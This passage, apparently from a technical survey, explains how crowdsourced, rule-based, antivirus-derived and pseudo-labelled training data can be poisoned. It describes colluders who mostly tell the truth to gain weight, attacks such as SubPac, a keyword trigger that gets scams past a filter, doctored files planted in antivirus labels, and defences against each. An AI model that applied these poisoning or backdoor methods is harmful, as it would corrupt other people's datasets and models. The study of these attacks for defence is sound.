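|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spam | Spam | Spam | Legitimate | 0.75 |
| 2 | Spam | Spam | Spam | Legitimate | 0.75 |
| 3 | Spam | Spam | Legitimate | Legitimate | 0.50 |
| 4 | Legitimate | Legitimate | Legitimate | Spam | 0.25 |
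| 5 | Legitimate | Legitimate | Legitimate | Spam | 0.25 |
| 6 | Legitimate | Legitimate | Spam | Spam | 0.50 |

Majority voting leaves messages 3 and 6 undecided. Dawid–Skene can start by treating each message's share of spam votes as the probability that it is spam. These probabilities add up to 3, so an estimated three messages in the table are spam and three are legitimate.

The maximisation step comes first here. Worker A answered "spam" for messages 1, 2 and 3, whose estimated probabilities of being spam add up to 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.50 = 2. These messages therefore count as 2 of the three spam messages and 1 of the three legitimate ones, so A's estimated probability of answering "spam" is 2/3 for spam and 1/3 for legitimate mail. B and C have the same estimates. D has the reverse, 1/3 for spam and 2/3 for legitimate mail.

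The expectation step then recalculates message 3, which A and B called spam and C and D called legitimate:

- If it is spam: 1/2 × 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/81.
- If it is legitimate: 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 1/81.

The probability of spam is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.80, which breaks the tie. D's vote for "legitimate" raised this probability, because D gives that answer more often for spam than for legitimate mail. The probability of spam rises to 0.94 for messages 1 and 2, and falls to 0.20 for message 6 and to 0.06 for messages 4 and 5.

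The next maximisation step separates C from A and B, with estimated accuracies of 0.89 for A and B, 0.69 for C and 0.11 for D. Because the two labels mirror each other in this table, each vote has a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the worker's accuracy. The weights are 2.1 for A and B, 0.8 for C and −2.1 for D. A's vote counts about 2.6 times as much as C's, and D's counts as much as A's but towards the opposite label. A worker who guessed at random would have a weight of 0.

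We can't tell from the answers alone whether D is wrong or A and B are, because the model would fit the table equally well if every label and every confusion matrix were swapped. Starting from the vote shares chooses between these two fits by assuming, in effect, that most workers are right more often than not. This assumption may fail if enough workers collude.

Ibrahim and colleagues report the share of wrong labels after aggregation for three MTurk datasets with two possible answers:

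| Dataset | Items | Workers | Majority voting | Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (relevance of documents) | 19,033 | 762 | 34.85% | 30.02% |
| Bluebird (bird photos) | 108 | 39 | 21.29% | 12.03% |
| RTE (whether one text follows from another) | 800 | 164 | 10.31% | 7.25% |

Dawid–Skene did better on all three, but its 30% error rate on TREC shows that it can't extract good labels from very poor answers. It also needs many answers per worker. With 1,000 classes, each worker's confusion matrix has a million entries, so a simpler version gives each worker a single accuracy and assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely. The standard model also doesn't account for some items being harder than others, though later versions estimate each item's difficulty.

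### Gold questions and reputation

Gold questions are items whose answers the client already knows, mixed in with the rest. They measure a worker's accuracy without relying on other workers' answers. Russakovsky and colleagues used them to monitor the workers who checked the boxes others had drawn around objects. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, even a few known answers can improve the Dawid–Skene estimates.

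A short test can't separate good workers from bad ones perfectly. Suppose each worker gets 20 yes-or-no gold questions and needs 16 correct answers to pass. Someone who guesses will pass only 0.6% of the time, but a worker who is right 80% of the time will fail 37% of the time. Lowering the pass mark to 14 cuts that failure rate to 9%, but lets about 6% of guessers through.

The choice of gold questions also affects which bad work is caught. In *Neglected Free Lunch*, about 360 of the 480 images in a task already belonged to ImageNet. The researchers rejected work if the worker selected fewer than a third of these, or fewer than 30 images in total. These rules catch workers who select almost nothing, but on their own they would accept someone who selected every image.

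Platforms also keep reputation scores, usually the share of a worker's past submissions that clients approved. Many clients admit only workers with scores above some minimum, such as 98%. But a client who approves bad work raises the worker's score, so the scores are only as reliable as earlier clients' checks.

### Workers who ask a chatbot

In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026) recruited 250 people with approval rates above 98% to take a survey on drones and privacy for *A Penny for Your Prompts*. They looked for signs, such as pasted text, that participants had used a language model for at least one written answer. In the standard version of the survey, they flagged 8% of participants on Prolific, another crowdsourcing platform, and 83.7% on MTurk. Each group had only about 50 people, and Xu and Malkin couldn't confirm who had used a model. Still, requiring a high approval rate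 did not keep out workers who showed these signs.

In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) observed the behaviour more directly by matching the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to 712,930 submissions. All of the workers used ChatGPT at least weekly. About 68% had used it for a submission at least once, but only 1% of all submissions were assisted. The 5% of workers with the most assisted submissions accounted for 64% of them. Clients approved 99.6% of assisted submissions, almost the same share as for the rest, so they can tell very little from approval rates about who uses a chatbot. Among the assisted submissions that clients had either approved or rejected, 60 were known to have instructions forbidding AI, and clients approved all of them.

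The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Xu and Malkin counted people who took one survey with written questions, while Sehgal and colleagues counted submissions of every kind over more than three years. The second study also covers only Prolific and ChatGPT, so it may have missed some use of other chatbots. Neither study measured labelling specifically, but half of the assisted submissions in the second involved choices, ratings or exact answers, the usual forms of labels.

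Workers who consult the same chatbot tend to make the same mistakes, which matters when their labels are combined. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* and found that 44 of the 100 who had crowdsourced written answers had noticed answers generated by language models. Of those 44, 14 recognised them partly because different workers gave very similar answers.

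Suppose two of the five workers in the voting example copy their answers from a chatbot that is also right 80% of the time. The majority is now right 89.6% of the time instead of 94.2%, the same as with three independent workers. If three workers copy, the chatbot's answer always wins, and accuracy falls to 80%. If that chatbot were right 95% of the time, the labels would be slightly better than those from five independent workers. But the client would be paying five workers for one chatbot's answers, and all of the chatbot's systematic mistakes would end up in the labels.

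Dawid–Skene can make this worse, because it treats agreement as a sign of reliability. In the six-message table, A and B gave identical answers and received the highest weights. They would have received the same weights if both had pasted those answers from the same chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues describe extensions that first look for groups of workers with unusually similar answers, then count each group's shared opinion as one vote. In a simulation with 80 workers in four groups, this gave more accurate labels than the standard method. Similar answers can also have innocent causes, such as shared training. Volkov and colleagues warn that the model suggestions on their annotators' screens may have nudged the annotators towards the same labels.

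## How malicious workers change crowdsourced labels

An adversary who controls several worker accounts can choose which mistakes the accounts share, and can make those mistakes rarely enough that the accounts look reliable. Workers who consult the same chatbot also share mistakes, but by accident.

### Careless workers, spammers and colluders

Careless workers try to answer correctly but often make mistakes. Spammers answer at random, sometimes with a bot, to collect the payment. *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks* (Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes both from poisoners, who plan their wrong answers to make the combined label wrong.

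The table shows how much two workers can change the result of a five-worker vote when the other three are honest and each right 80% of the time.

| The other two workers | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Honest, right 80% of the time | 94.2% |
| Careless, right 60% of the time | 86.9% |
| Spammers who guess | 82.4% |
| Colluders who always give the wrong answer | 51.2% |

A majority vote of the three honest workers alone would be right 89.6% of the time, so even the two spammers lower accuracy slightly. Each spammer is right half the time by chance, and their votes often cancel out. Two colluders always vote for the same wrong label, so the majority is right only if all three honest workers are, which has a probability of 0.8³ = 0.512.

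Two workers who always answer wrongly will give the same answer to a yes-or-no question. When there are more than two possible labels, they have to choose the same wrong one to avoid splitting their votes.

### Why an adversary mostly tells the truth

Because the Dawid–Skene model weights votes by estimated accuracy, constant lying backfires.

Suppose the three honest workers and two liars all answer thousands of yes-or-no questions, and the software uses the simple version with one accuracy per worker. If it starts from the majority vote, the liars match the majority's label 48.8% of the time and each honest worker matches it 71.2% of the time. The software therefore gives the liars almost no weight in the next round. The honest workers now determine the labels, which are right 89.6% of the time. The liars match these labels only about 10% of the time, so the software begins to count their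 votes towards the opposite answer. Two rounds later every label is right, because the opposite of a constant liar's answer to a yes-or-no question is always correct.

The liars do much better if they tell the truth on 90% of the items and lie together on the rest. They then match the majority's label 94% of the time, compared with 80% for an honest worker. The formula ln(p / (1 − p)) converts these rates into weights of about 2.8 for each liar and 1.4 for each honest worker. The two liars have a combined weight of 5.6 against 4.1 for the three honest workers, so the liars win even when all three honest workers disagree with them. The labels are therefore wrong on every item the liars lie about, whereas majority voting would have got 51.2% of those items right.

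The attack works because the model uses a single estimate of a worker's reliability for all items of a class. An adversary can raise that estimate by correctly labeling items they don't care about, which gives their wrong labels more weight on the few items they want to corrupt.

Tahmasebian and colleagues found the same reversal when they compared eight aggregation methods. When malicious workers always lied, Dawid–Skene was among the most robust methods, though its accuracy collapsed once they made up 40% to 50% of the crowd. When they lied only about a chosen 10% or 20% of the items, Dawid–Skene kept its overall accuracy but was one of the worst methods on the targeted items. Adding more attackers raised overall accuracy because they answered the other items correctly, so a client who checked only that figure would think the labels had improved.

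This simple attack only requires the attackers to know the right answers to most of the items. They do not need to see other workers' answers or know how the answers are aggregated.

### Disguised attacks

An attacker who can see the honest answers can also work out which items are easiest to change. Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, designed such an attack on Dawid–Skene for tasks with two possible labels. The attacker chooses the malicious workers' answers to maximise

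(number of final labels changed) + λ Σ (α + β),

where α and β are the probabilities, as Dawid–Skene estimates them, that a malicious worker labels each of the two classes correctly. The sum runs over all the malicious workers. Miao and colleagues set λ to 1.

As in the attack on LASSO, every change to the poison also changes the model that the attacker is trying to predict. Miao and colleagues therefore alternate between running Dawid–Skene on the honest and malicious answers together and adjusting each malicious answer slightly in the direction that raises the total. During the search, a malicious answer can be any number between 0 and 1, and they round it at the end. They also replace the count of changed labels with a smooth approximation, because the count stays the same until a label flips and so can't show which direction to move in.

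They tested the attack by adding simulated malicious workers to three real MTurk datasets:

| Dataset | Question | Items | Honest workers | Answers per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duchenne Smile | Is this smile genuine? | 2,134 | 64 | 8.3 |
| Product | Do these descriptions match the same product? | 8,315 | 176 | 3 |
| Sentiment | Is this tweet positive about the company? | 1,000 | 85 | 20 |

When 27% of the workers were malicious, the attack changed nearly 50% of the final labels in the smile dataset. Random answers and constant lying changed very few. Even two malicious workers using the attack, each answering 250 questions, changed more than 10% of the labels. The attack changed no more than about 2% of the tweet labels, even with 27% malicious workers.

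The tweet labels probably resisted the attacks in large part because each tweet had twenty answers. Tahmasebian and colleagues found that more answers per item make attacks harder. But the product dataset had only three answers per item, and its labels still changed less than those in the smile dataset. Genuine smiles are hard to recognise, so the honest votes on them were probably closer to a tie.

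When 5% of workers were malicious, the attack also led Dawid–Skene to rate them as highly reliable compared with the honest workers. A client who used these ratings to decide whom to dismiss would probably have kept the malicious ones.

Tahmasebian and colleagues criticise using the number of changed labels to measure success, because some of those labels may have been wrong before the attack and right afterwards, so the number of changes may exceed the number of new errors. In their main tests, Miao and colleagues assume that the attacker sees every honest answer, perhaps by intercepting traffic to the platform. They reran the attack with 3% of the workers malicious and the attacker able to see the answers to between 30% and 100% of the items. The attack still beat random answers and constant lying, but its advantage shrank as the attacker saw less.

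### Attacking an unknown method

Crowdsourcing platforms rarely publish how they combine votes, and many let workers pick their own tasks. *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents SubPac, an attack for this situation. The attacker chooses which items to label and how to label them, within a fixed total number of answers.

SubPac treats many aggregation methods as forms of weighted voting. In majority voting every vote has the same weight, while in Dawid–Skene the weights are the logarithms of the entries in each worker's confusion matrix. The attacker doesn't know which method is in use, so they pick one as a substitute. They then search for answers that change as many of the substitute's labels as possible while staying close to the labels it gave before the attack. In practice, the malicious workers focus on items that the honest workers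 disagree on, where a few votes can change the label without standing out.

Chen and colleagues tried four substitutes against eight target methods. They defined success as the share of previously correct labels that became wrong. Attacks designed on simple or weighted majority voting made at most 6% of Dawid–Skene's correct labels wrong. Attacks designed on Dawid–Skene itself made between 14% and 93% wrong, depending on the dataset, and transferred fairly well to other methods. The table gives the average success across all eight targets, with Dawid–Skene or ZenCrowd, a simpler relative, as the substitute. Five malicious workers joined each dataset, and each could label up to half of the items.

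| Dataset | Malicious share of workers | Malicious share of answers | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temp (order of events in a text) | 6.2% | 20% | 26% |
| RTE (whether one text follows from another) | 3.0% | 20% | 41% |
| Sentiment | 5.6% | 11% | 11% |
| Product | 2.8% | 45% | 55% |

The share of answers that come from malicious workers is a better measure of the attack's size than the share of workers who are malicious. In the RTE dataset, an honest worker answered 49 questions on average, while a malicious one answered 400. A cap on answers per account would have made this attack much weaker or forced the attacker to open many more accounts.

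SubPac was much weaker when the attacker saw the honest answers to only 30% of the items. Against weighted majority voting, its success fell to between 0.16% and 1.84%. The malicious workers in this test also had little choice of targets, because they labelled as many items as they could see. A platform can easily hide other people's answers from workers, and this result suggests that doing so removes most of the danger from this kind of attack.

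Chen and colleagues also tested two malicious workers on ten gold questions and concluded that they seemed more able than the honest workers on average. Their figures support this on two of the four datasets. The malicious workers scored 87% on the tweets and 91% on the products, while the honest workers scored 80% and 79%. On Temp and RTE, the malicious workers scored about nine points lower, but that is less than one question in ten, so the test would be unlikely to expose them there either.

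### Numeric answers

Some tasks ask for a number, such as how sad a text is on a scale from −100 to 100. An attacker can shift the result slightly without having to change it from one category to another. If nine honest answers average 20 and a malicious worker answers 100, the mean rises to 28, or to 34.5 if the software gives that worker double weight.

Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, attacked two methods that weight workers in this way. One of them, CRH (conflict resolution on heterogeneous data), alternates between taking a weighted average for each item and updating each worker's weight:

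w = log(all workers' total squared distance from the averages / this worker's squared distance).

A worker who stays close to the averages gets a high weight, so the attackers give ordinary answers on targeted items they are unlikely to shift and use the weight they gain to shift the other targeted items. The second method, GTM (Gaussian truth model), estimates a variance for each worker and has the same weakness. When 20% of the workers were malicious, both methods rated them as more reliable than the honest workers.

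Fang and colleagues used one synthetic dataset and two real ones, Emotion and Weather. Emotion contains 7,000 ratings of 700 texts by 38 workers, and Weather contains temperature forecasts for 88 US cities from 152 sources. When 10% of the workers were malicious, the average error on 60 targeted texts in Emotion reached 93.69 under CRH. This error is a squared distance, so the typical shift was closer to √93.69 ≈ 9.7 points on the 200-point scale.

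They also tested two defences. The first, Median-of-Weighted-Average, sorts the answers for each item by size, splits them into groups, takes the weighted average of each group and uses the median of those averages. Suppose eight honest workers answer 14, 16, 18, 20, 20, 22, 24 and 26, and two malicious workers answer 100. The honest answers have a mean of 20, but the malicious ones raise the overall mean to 36. Sorting the answers into five pairs and weighting everyone equally gives averages of 15, 19, 21, 25 and 100. Their median is 21, only 1 above the honest mean.

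The second defence, Maximize Influence of Estimation, measures how much the results would change without each worker and removes the workers with the most influence. It reduced the error further, but the client must know that an attack is under way and how many workers are malicious. If the client overestimates that number, the defence will also remove honest workers.

Both defences weaken as the number of attackers grows. When 30% of workers in the Weather dataset were malicious, the median defence still left an average squared error of 14.57 under the attack designed for CRH, a root-mean-square error of about 3.8 degrees.

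### Finding colluders by how often they agree

Disguised colluders may be detectable from how often they agree with one another, even when their estimated reliability doesn't reveal them. The two liars who told the truth 90% of the time each agree with an honest worker of 80% accuracy on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the items, just as an honest worker with 90% accuracy would. But the liars agree with each other on every item, while two independent workers with 90% accuracy would agree on only 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them.

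Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, turned this idea into a general method. It uses second-order statistics, which here means how often each pair of workers gives the same answer. Under Dawid–Skene, the agreement rate of two honest workers m and m′ is

σ = v_m · v_m′,

where v_m lists the K² entries of worker m's confusion matrix, scaled by how common each label is, and K is the number of labels. In a large crowd, K² numbers per worker thus determine every honest worker's agreement with everyone else. Colluders' agreement with each other needn't fit this pattern.

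The method works as follows:

1. The software computes the table of agreement rates and separates it into a part that fits the simple pattern and a part containing isolated exceptions.
2. It tries to express each worker's column of the table as a combination of other workers' columns, and splits the workers into two groups accordingly.
3. The client identifies the honest group, either because it contains one worker they trust or because it is the larger one.
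4. The software merges the suspected adversaries' answers into a single vote per item and adds it to the honest workers' votes. It then runs Dawid–Skene on the result.

The method requires more than K² honest workers who answer independently and do better than chance, where K is the number of possible labels. That is at least 5 honest workers for two labels, at least 101 for ten, and more than a million for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The method allows adversaries to see all the items and coordinate freely, but assumes they can't see the honest workers' answers. Miao's and Chen's strongest attackers can see those answers.

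In a simulation with 60 workers, three labels and 5,000 items, the adversaries all gave the same wrong answer on half of the items and the correct answer on the rest. The new method identified the adversaries almost perfectly. As their number grew, accuracy under standard Dawid–Skene soon fell to about 50%, while the new method stayed accurate with many more of them. With one trusted worker, it often worked even when most workers were adversaries.

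Adversaries who imitated honest mistakes on the other items were harder to find. When they made up 30% of the workers and corrupted only a small share of the items, the method put all the workers in one group and detected no adversaries. On six real datasets it usually gave more accurate labels than the alternatives, but the simulated adversaries there corrupted 50% or 90% of the items. The tests therefore provide little evidence about how the method handles an adversary who wants to change a few dozen labels, which may be enough for a targeted attack.

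### One person with many accounts

All these studies count accounts, and one person can open several. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. To reach the 27% share that changed half of the smile labels, an attacker would have needed at most 24 accounts alongside the 64 honest workers. An attacker needs more accounts to reach the same share of a larger crowd. Ibrahim and colleagues put the number of MTurk workers who labelled ImageNet at about 25,000, so even a 3% share would have required over 750 accounts.

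How a platform assigns items matters as much as the number of accounts an attacker controls. If workers choose their own items, three fake accounts can control any five-worker vote they join in time. If the platform assigns workers at random, an attacker with 20% of the accounts will have a majority of the five votes on only 5.8% of the items and can't choose which ones. With 40% of the accounts, this rises to 32%.

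An attacker who copied the same answers into every account would create the excess agreement that Traganitis and Giannakis look for, so a careful attacker would add different honest-looking mistakes to each account. Tahmasebian and colleagues note that Sybil detection traditionally uses other evidence, such as IP addresses and connections between accounts. More recent crowdsourcing methods combine gold questions with grouping similar workers. A platform can use this evidence alongside a robust aggregation method, since an attacker who passes one check may fail the other.

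### Pay and sabotage

Bad answers on a platform are weak evidence of poisoning, because most ways of producing them also save time. Saving time is the simplest explanation for the chatbot-written submissions that Xu and Malkin, and Sehgal and colleagues, found among paid workers. A worker who wants to save time doesn't care which label an item gets, and a client can discourage them by refusing to pay for failed gold questions.

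A saboteur may accept losing pay. A disguised attack may not reduce the saboteur's pay, because the client pays for the correct answers that make the account look reliable. Some attackers have a more personal goal, like the driver in Tahmasebian and colleagues' example who reports false traffic jams to Waze, a navigation app, to keep other cars off a road. Fang and colleagues suggest that a company might corrupt a competitor's data.

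Researchers simulated the malicious workers in all of these experiments. The results show how much such workers could change the labels, but not whether annotators have ever deliberately poisoned a dataset that a company used to train a product. Establishing that would require evidence of intent, such as messages between workers or payments from someone who gained from the errors. The labels alone rarely provide such evidence, because a worker who mislabels 10% of the items on purpose can look more accurate than an honest colleague who mislabels 20%.

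## Labels from rules, scanners, models and user reports

Paid annotators can't keep up with all the mail a provider receives or all the new files that reach an antivirus company, so dataset owners also take labels from hand-written rules, virus scanners, other models and users' clicks. A faulty rule can mislabel every item it applies to, whereas an annotator's slip affects only one label. An attacker who finds such a fault can corrupt hundreds of labels by making the same small change to hundreds of inputs, without controlling any annotator's account.

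### Rules that vote

*Data Programming* (2016) proposed a way to build training sets from many imperfect rules, an approach now called programmatic weak supervision. Each rule is a labelling function, a short program that either labels an item or abstains. *The Lean Data Scientist* (2022) gives the example of a function that returns "spam" if an email contains a link or a request for money, and another that returns "no-spam" if the sender is in the recipient's contact list. Neither is good enough alone, so software called a label model combines their outputs, much as Dawid–Skene combines workers' labels. It estimates each function's accuracy from how often the functions agree, and gives each item a probability for each label.

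A labelling function can also look up labels in a database. *Snorkel* (2017), which introduced a popular system built on labelling functions, describes functions that use a database of chemicals and the diseases they are linked to. If a text mentions a chemical and a disease that the database lists as a pair, the function votes that the text describes a real link. Anyone who can add a false entry to such a database can therefore make the function mislabel every text that mentions the pair.

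People don't have to write all the labelling functions themselves. *Can Large Language Models Design Accurate Label Functions?* (2023) lists several tools that help. Snuba learns simple functions from a small labelled dataset, and others propose candidates for a person to check. *Language Models in the Loop* (2022) uses questions to a language model as labelling functions.

Outsiders usually can't edit the functions, but they write the items that the functions read. Suppose a mail provider uses three rules, each of which abstains if neither condition applies:

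| Rule | Votes "spam" if | Votes "legitimate" if | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link | A link leads to a website less than a month old | All links lead to older websites | 80% |
| Sender | The sending server has a bad record | The recipient has written to the sender before | 90% |
| Phrase | The text contains "claim your prize" | The text contains "invoice number" | 90% |

A scam from an unknown server links to a new website. Only the link rule applies, so the label model gives the message an 80% probability of being spam, assuming spam and legitimate mail are equally common. The scammer then adds "invoice number" to the footer, which triggers the phrase rule. The link rule favours spam by 4 to 1 (80% to 20%) and the phrase rule favours legitimate mail by 9 to 1, so the probability of spam falls to 4 / (4 + 9) = 31%. If the scammer sends 300 copies with this footer, all 300 get the wrong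 label.

The label model might detect that the phrase rule has become unreliable by estimating each rule's accuracy from how often the rules agree. Let a = 2p − 1 for a rule with accuracy p. If the three rules make their mistakes independently, the share of messages on which two rules agree minus the share on which they disagree equals the product of their a values. The three pairs of rules give three equations, which the label model can solve for the three accuracies.

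Before the attack, the link and phrase rules both vote on 3,000 messages and agree on 74% of them. The scams add 300 disagreements, which lowers the agreement rate to 67%. Solving the equations again lowers the phrase rule's estimated accuracy from 90% to 84%. It also lowers the link rule's from 80% to 75%, even though the link rule was right about every scam, because the model cannot determine from a disagreement which rule was wrong. The sender rule's estimated accuracy rises to 97%, although it abstained on all the scams. With the new estimates, each scam has a 37% probability of being spam and still gets the label "legitimate".

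The phrase "invoice number" can also become a trigger that gets later scams past a filter trained on those 300 messages, because they contain the phrase next to scam text and are labeled "legitimate". The attacker has to guess the rule, but keyword rules are common, according to *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (2022), and ordinary business phrases are easy to try. The recipient's history with the sender is much harder to fake, because the sender doesn't write it.

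### Virus scanners as annotators

Malware researchers get most of their labels from VirusTotal. Anyone can upload a file to the service, which scans it with about 70 antivirus engines and shows which ones flag it as malicious. VirusTotal gives no overall verdict, so researchers usually choose a threshold t and label a file as malware if at least t engines flag it.

*Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 115 papers that used VirusTotal between 2008 and 2018. Of the 93 that explained how they handled the results, 50 used a threshold of one. In 104 of the 115, the researchers relied on a single scan and did not consider that verdicts might change.

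Antivirus engines change their verdicts very often. Zhu and colleagues picked 14,423 Windows programs that users had first submitted to VirusTotal on 31 August 2018. About half had been flagged by at least one engine that day. They had VirusTotal rescan all the programs every day for more than a year and analysed the verdicts of 65 engines, which changed 2.57 million times. More than half of these changes were part of glitches in which an engine switched its verdict and switched back the next day. Of the files that no engine had flagged on the first day, only 19% remained unflagged throughout the study.

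About 67% of the changes followed an update to the engine. In another 15%, the engine labeled the same file differently on consecutive days, although its version number and update date hadn't changed. Zhu and colleagues couldn't explain these cases.

A sensible threshold keeps most of these changes from affecting the label, because one engine's change rarely moves the total across the threshold. The table shows how many files changed label at least once during the study.

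| Engines needed to label a file as malware | Files whose label changed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 41.6% |
| 2 | 3.1% |
| 40 | 30.2% |
| 50 | 45.0% |

Any threshold from 2 to 31 kept the share below 10%, so a threshold of one, the most popular choice, was among the worst. Researchers who have to use it can reduce the share to 14% by scanning each file on three consecutive days and ignoring one-day glitches.

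A stable label can still be wrong. To test accuracy, Zhu and colleagues made files whose true labels they knew by obfuscating four known ransomware programs and two harmless programs with commercial tools. Obfuscation scrambles a program's code without changing what it does, and legitimate companies use it to protect their software from copying. Some engines, including some with a high reputation, flagged many of the harmless obfuscated files. An attacker could therefore get a harmless program labelled as malware by obfuscating it, without adding malicious code. The test used only six original programs, so it doesn't show how common such errors are in general.

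### Choosing a threshold

A higher threshold makes it harder for an attacker to get a harmless file labelled as malware, because more engines have to be fooled, but easier to hide malware, because more engines can detect the file before it is labelled as malware. *MH-1M* (2025), a dataset of 1.34 million Android apps, reports the same trade-off without an attacker. The same team had earlier built eight versions of a dataset, with thresholds from one to eight, and found that higher thresholds made the malware labels more trustworthy but missed much more of the malware.

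Many newer datasets avoid part of the problem by leaving out doubtful files. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) collected about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025. It labelled an app benign if no engine flagged it and malware if at least four did, and discarded apps with one to three detections. Under this rule, an attacker needs four false detections to get a harmless app labelled as malware, but only one to remove it from the dataset. Removing many harmless apps of one kind would leave the model with fewer examples of what such apps normally look like.

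*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) added a waiting period. The dataset covers 3.2 million files of six types, including Windows programs, Android apps and PDFs. A file counted as benign only if no engine flagged it in a scan at least 30 days after its first submission. It counted as malicious only if at least five products detected it and those products had no known ties to one another, such as shared ownership or a licensed engine.

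The delay matters because every engine may miss new malware at first. Joyce and colleagues gathered 6,315 files that no engine flagged initially but that later met the rule for malicious files. A pipeline that labelled files on the day they arrived would have labelled all 6,315 harmless. The delay gives antivirus companies time to detect new malware, but any malware they still miss after a month stays mislabelled.

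The right threshold changes over time because VirusTotal adds and removes engines. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) found that some of the removed engines had labelled apps correctly. *Maat* (2020) compared thresholds on hand-labelled apps between July and November 2019. Requiring three or four engines gave more accurate labels for recent apps than requiring one engine or half of them, but the accuracy of the methods fluctuated even over those four months. Both papers recommend rescanning the files and choosing the threshold again from the latest results. These results are compatible with Zhu and colleagues' finding that many thresholds give stable labels, because Zhu and colleagues measured whether labels changed, while *Maat* measured whether they were correct.

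Labels that name the malware's family, such as a particular strain of ransomware, are even less stable. Drebin, a widely used collection of Android malware from 2010 to 2012, took its family names from Kaspersky's engine. According to *AndroTruth* (2025), about 19% of those names change when researchers scan the files again. *AndroTruth* instead takes its labels from technical reports by malware experts, which gives each label a traceable source but limits the dataset to 8,172 samples.

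### When scanners copy one another

Counting engines' votes makes sense only if the engines reach their verdicts independently. Zhu and colleagues found groups of engines whose verdicts on the same files were nearly identical over time, and other engines that seemed to follow particular competitors. If four engines copy a fifth, requiring five votes gives no more protection against the fifth engine's mistakes than requiring one.

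*On the way to better testing*, a post on Kaspersky's Securelist blog, describes an experiment by a German computer magazine. The magazine created a harmless file, had Kaspersky add a false detection for it, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 antivirus engines flagged the file.

Kaspersky repeated the experiment in early 2010 with 20 harmless files and added false detections for ten of them. Within ten days, other companies had flagged all ten, and as many as 14 companies flagged the same file. The post admits that overcautious detection rules, not copying, probably explain some of these results. WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and Unacceptable Shortcuts* (2010), from the rival company ESET, adds that several companies flagged only one or two of the ten files. The maximum of 14 is therefore a poor guide to the count for a typical file. Even so, a single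 company's false verdict pushed some harmless files well past the thresholds that researchers use today.

The chief executive of the Russian company Dr.Web told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) about a similar experience. The company sent slightly modified harmless files to a testing laboratory and said they were harmless. Seven products flagged them anyway, and a week later half of all the products did. Dr.Web never flagged the files, so nobody had planted a false verdict for the others to copy.

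The companies had an incentive to copy each other's detections. Cheap product tests used hundreds of thousands of files that nobody had checked by hand, and treated a file as malware if enough scanners flagged it. A product that correctly passed a harmless file would lose points if its competitors had flagged it.

### Doctored files

Someone exploited this trust on a large scale. In March 2013, Microsoft's customers complained that its antivirus software had quarantined code for their printers. Dennis Batchelder, who led Microsoft's antimalware research, told Reuters that someone had taken a legitimate printer file and inserted malicious code. Microsoft's software had learned to flag the altered file, and it also flagged the original because the two looked so similar. Over the following months, his team found thousands of harmless files altered in this way.

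Other companies reported the same thing. Avast found doctored network drivers in several language versions. A former technology chief of AVG said such files came in waves, about four a year for four years, until early 2013. Kaspersky said an unknown party had tricked its software in November 2012 into flagging files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the games platform Steam.

As in the feature collisions of *Poison Frogs!*, the label was correct, because the altered file contained malicious code, and the damage came from the file's resemblance to a harmless one. The attacker did not need to influence any engine.

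Nobody has established who carried out the attacks. In August 2015, two anonymous former employees told Reuters that Kaspersky had run a secret campaign against its rivals for more than ten years, partly to punish companies that copied its detections. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer files. Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations false and said that antivirus companies had met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to discuss the attacks but had not found their source. Microsoft and AVG described the attacks on the record, so the attacks are much better documented than the accusation against Kaspersky.

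These attacks targeted antivirus products, and it is unclear how many of those products used machine learning. But a researcher who trained a classifier on VirusTotal's labels at the time would have received the same doctored files. Reuters reported that by 2015 security executives considered false detections much less of a problem, partly because companies had become less willing to accept a competitor's verdict without checking it.

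AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records a later case. Researchers at McAfee noticed an unusual number of reports about one ransomware family. Someone had used a tool called metame to produce many variants of a single file and submitted them within a short time. Some variants couldn't run but still got the family's label, so a classifier trained on them would learn partly from broken programs. The entry doesn't identify a motive or report harm to any model, so it doesn't establish that this was poisoning, as the title claims.

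### A model that labels its own training data

In semi-supervised learning, the owner labels a small part of the data and lets the model label the rest while it trains. One such method, FixMatch, reaches about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40 labelled images and about 50,000 unlabelled ones.

The labels that the model assigns are called pseudo-labels. For each unlabelled image, the model calculates a probability for each class. If the highest probability is at least a threshold τ, the method treats that class as the label and trains on it. For a batch of B images, the loss is

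(1/B) Σ 1[max(q_b) ≥ τ] × H(q̂_b, q_b),

where q_b is the list of probabilities for image b, q̂_b is the most probable class, and H is the cross-entropy, a loss that is small when the model gives that class a high probability. The term in square brackets is 1 if the model is confident enough and 0 otherwise, so uncertain images don't count. FixMatch also distorts the images heavily, for example by covering part of each one, and trains the model to give the distorted version the label it gave a lightly altered one.

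*The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* (Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr, 2022) showed that an attacker can exploit this without supplying any labels. The attacker adds images to the unlabelled data and can't tamper with the labelled data. They know the classes and the training method, but don't have the victim's data or know the network's architecture.

Older backdoor attacks failed almost completely in this setting, for three reasons:

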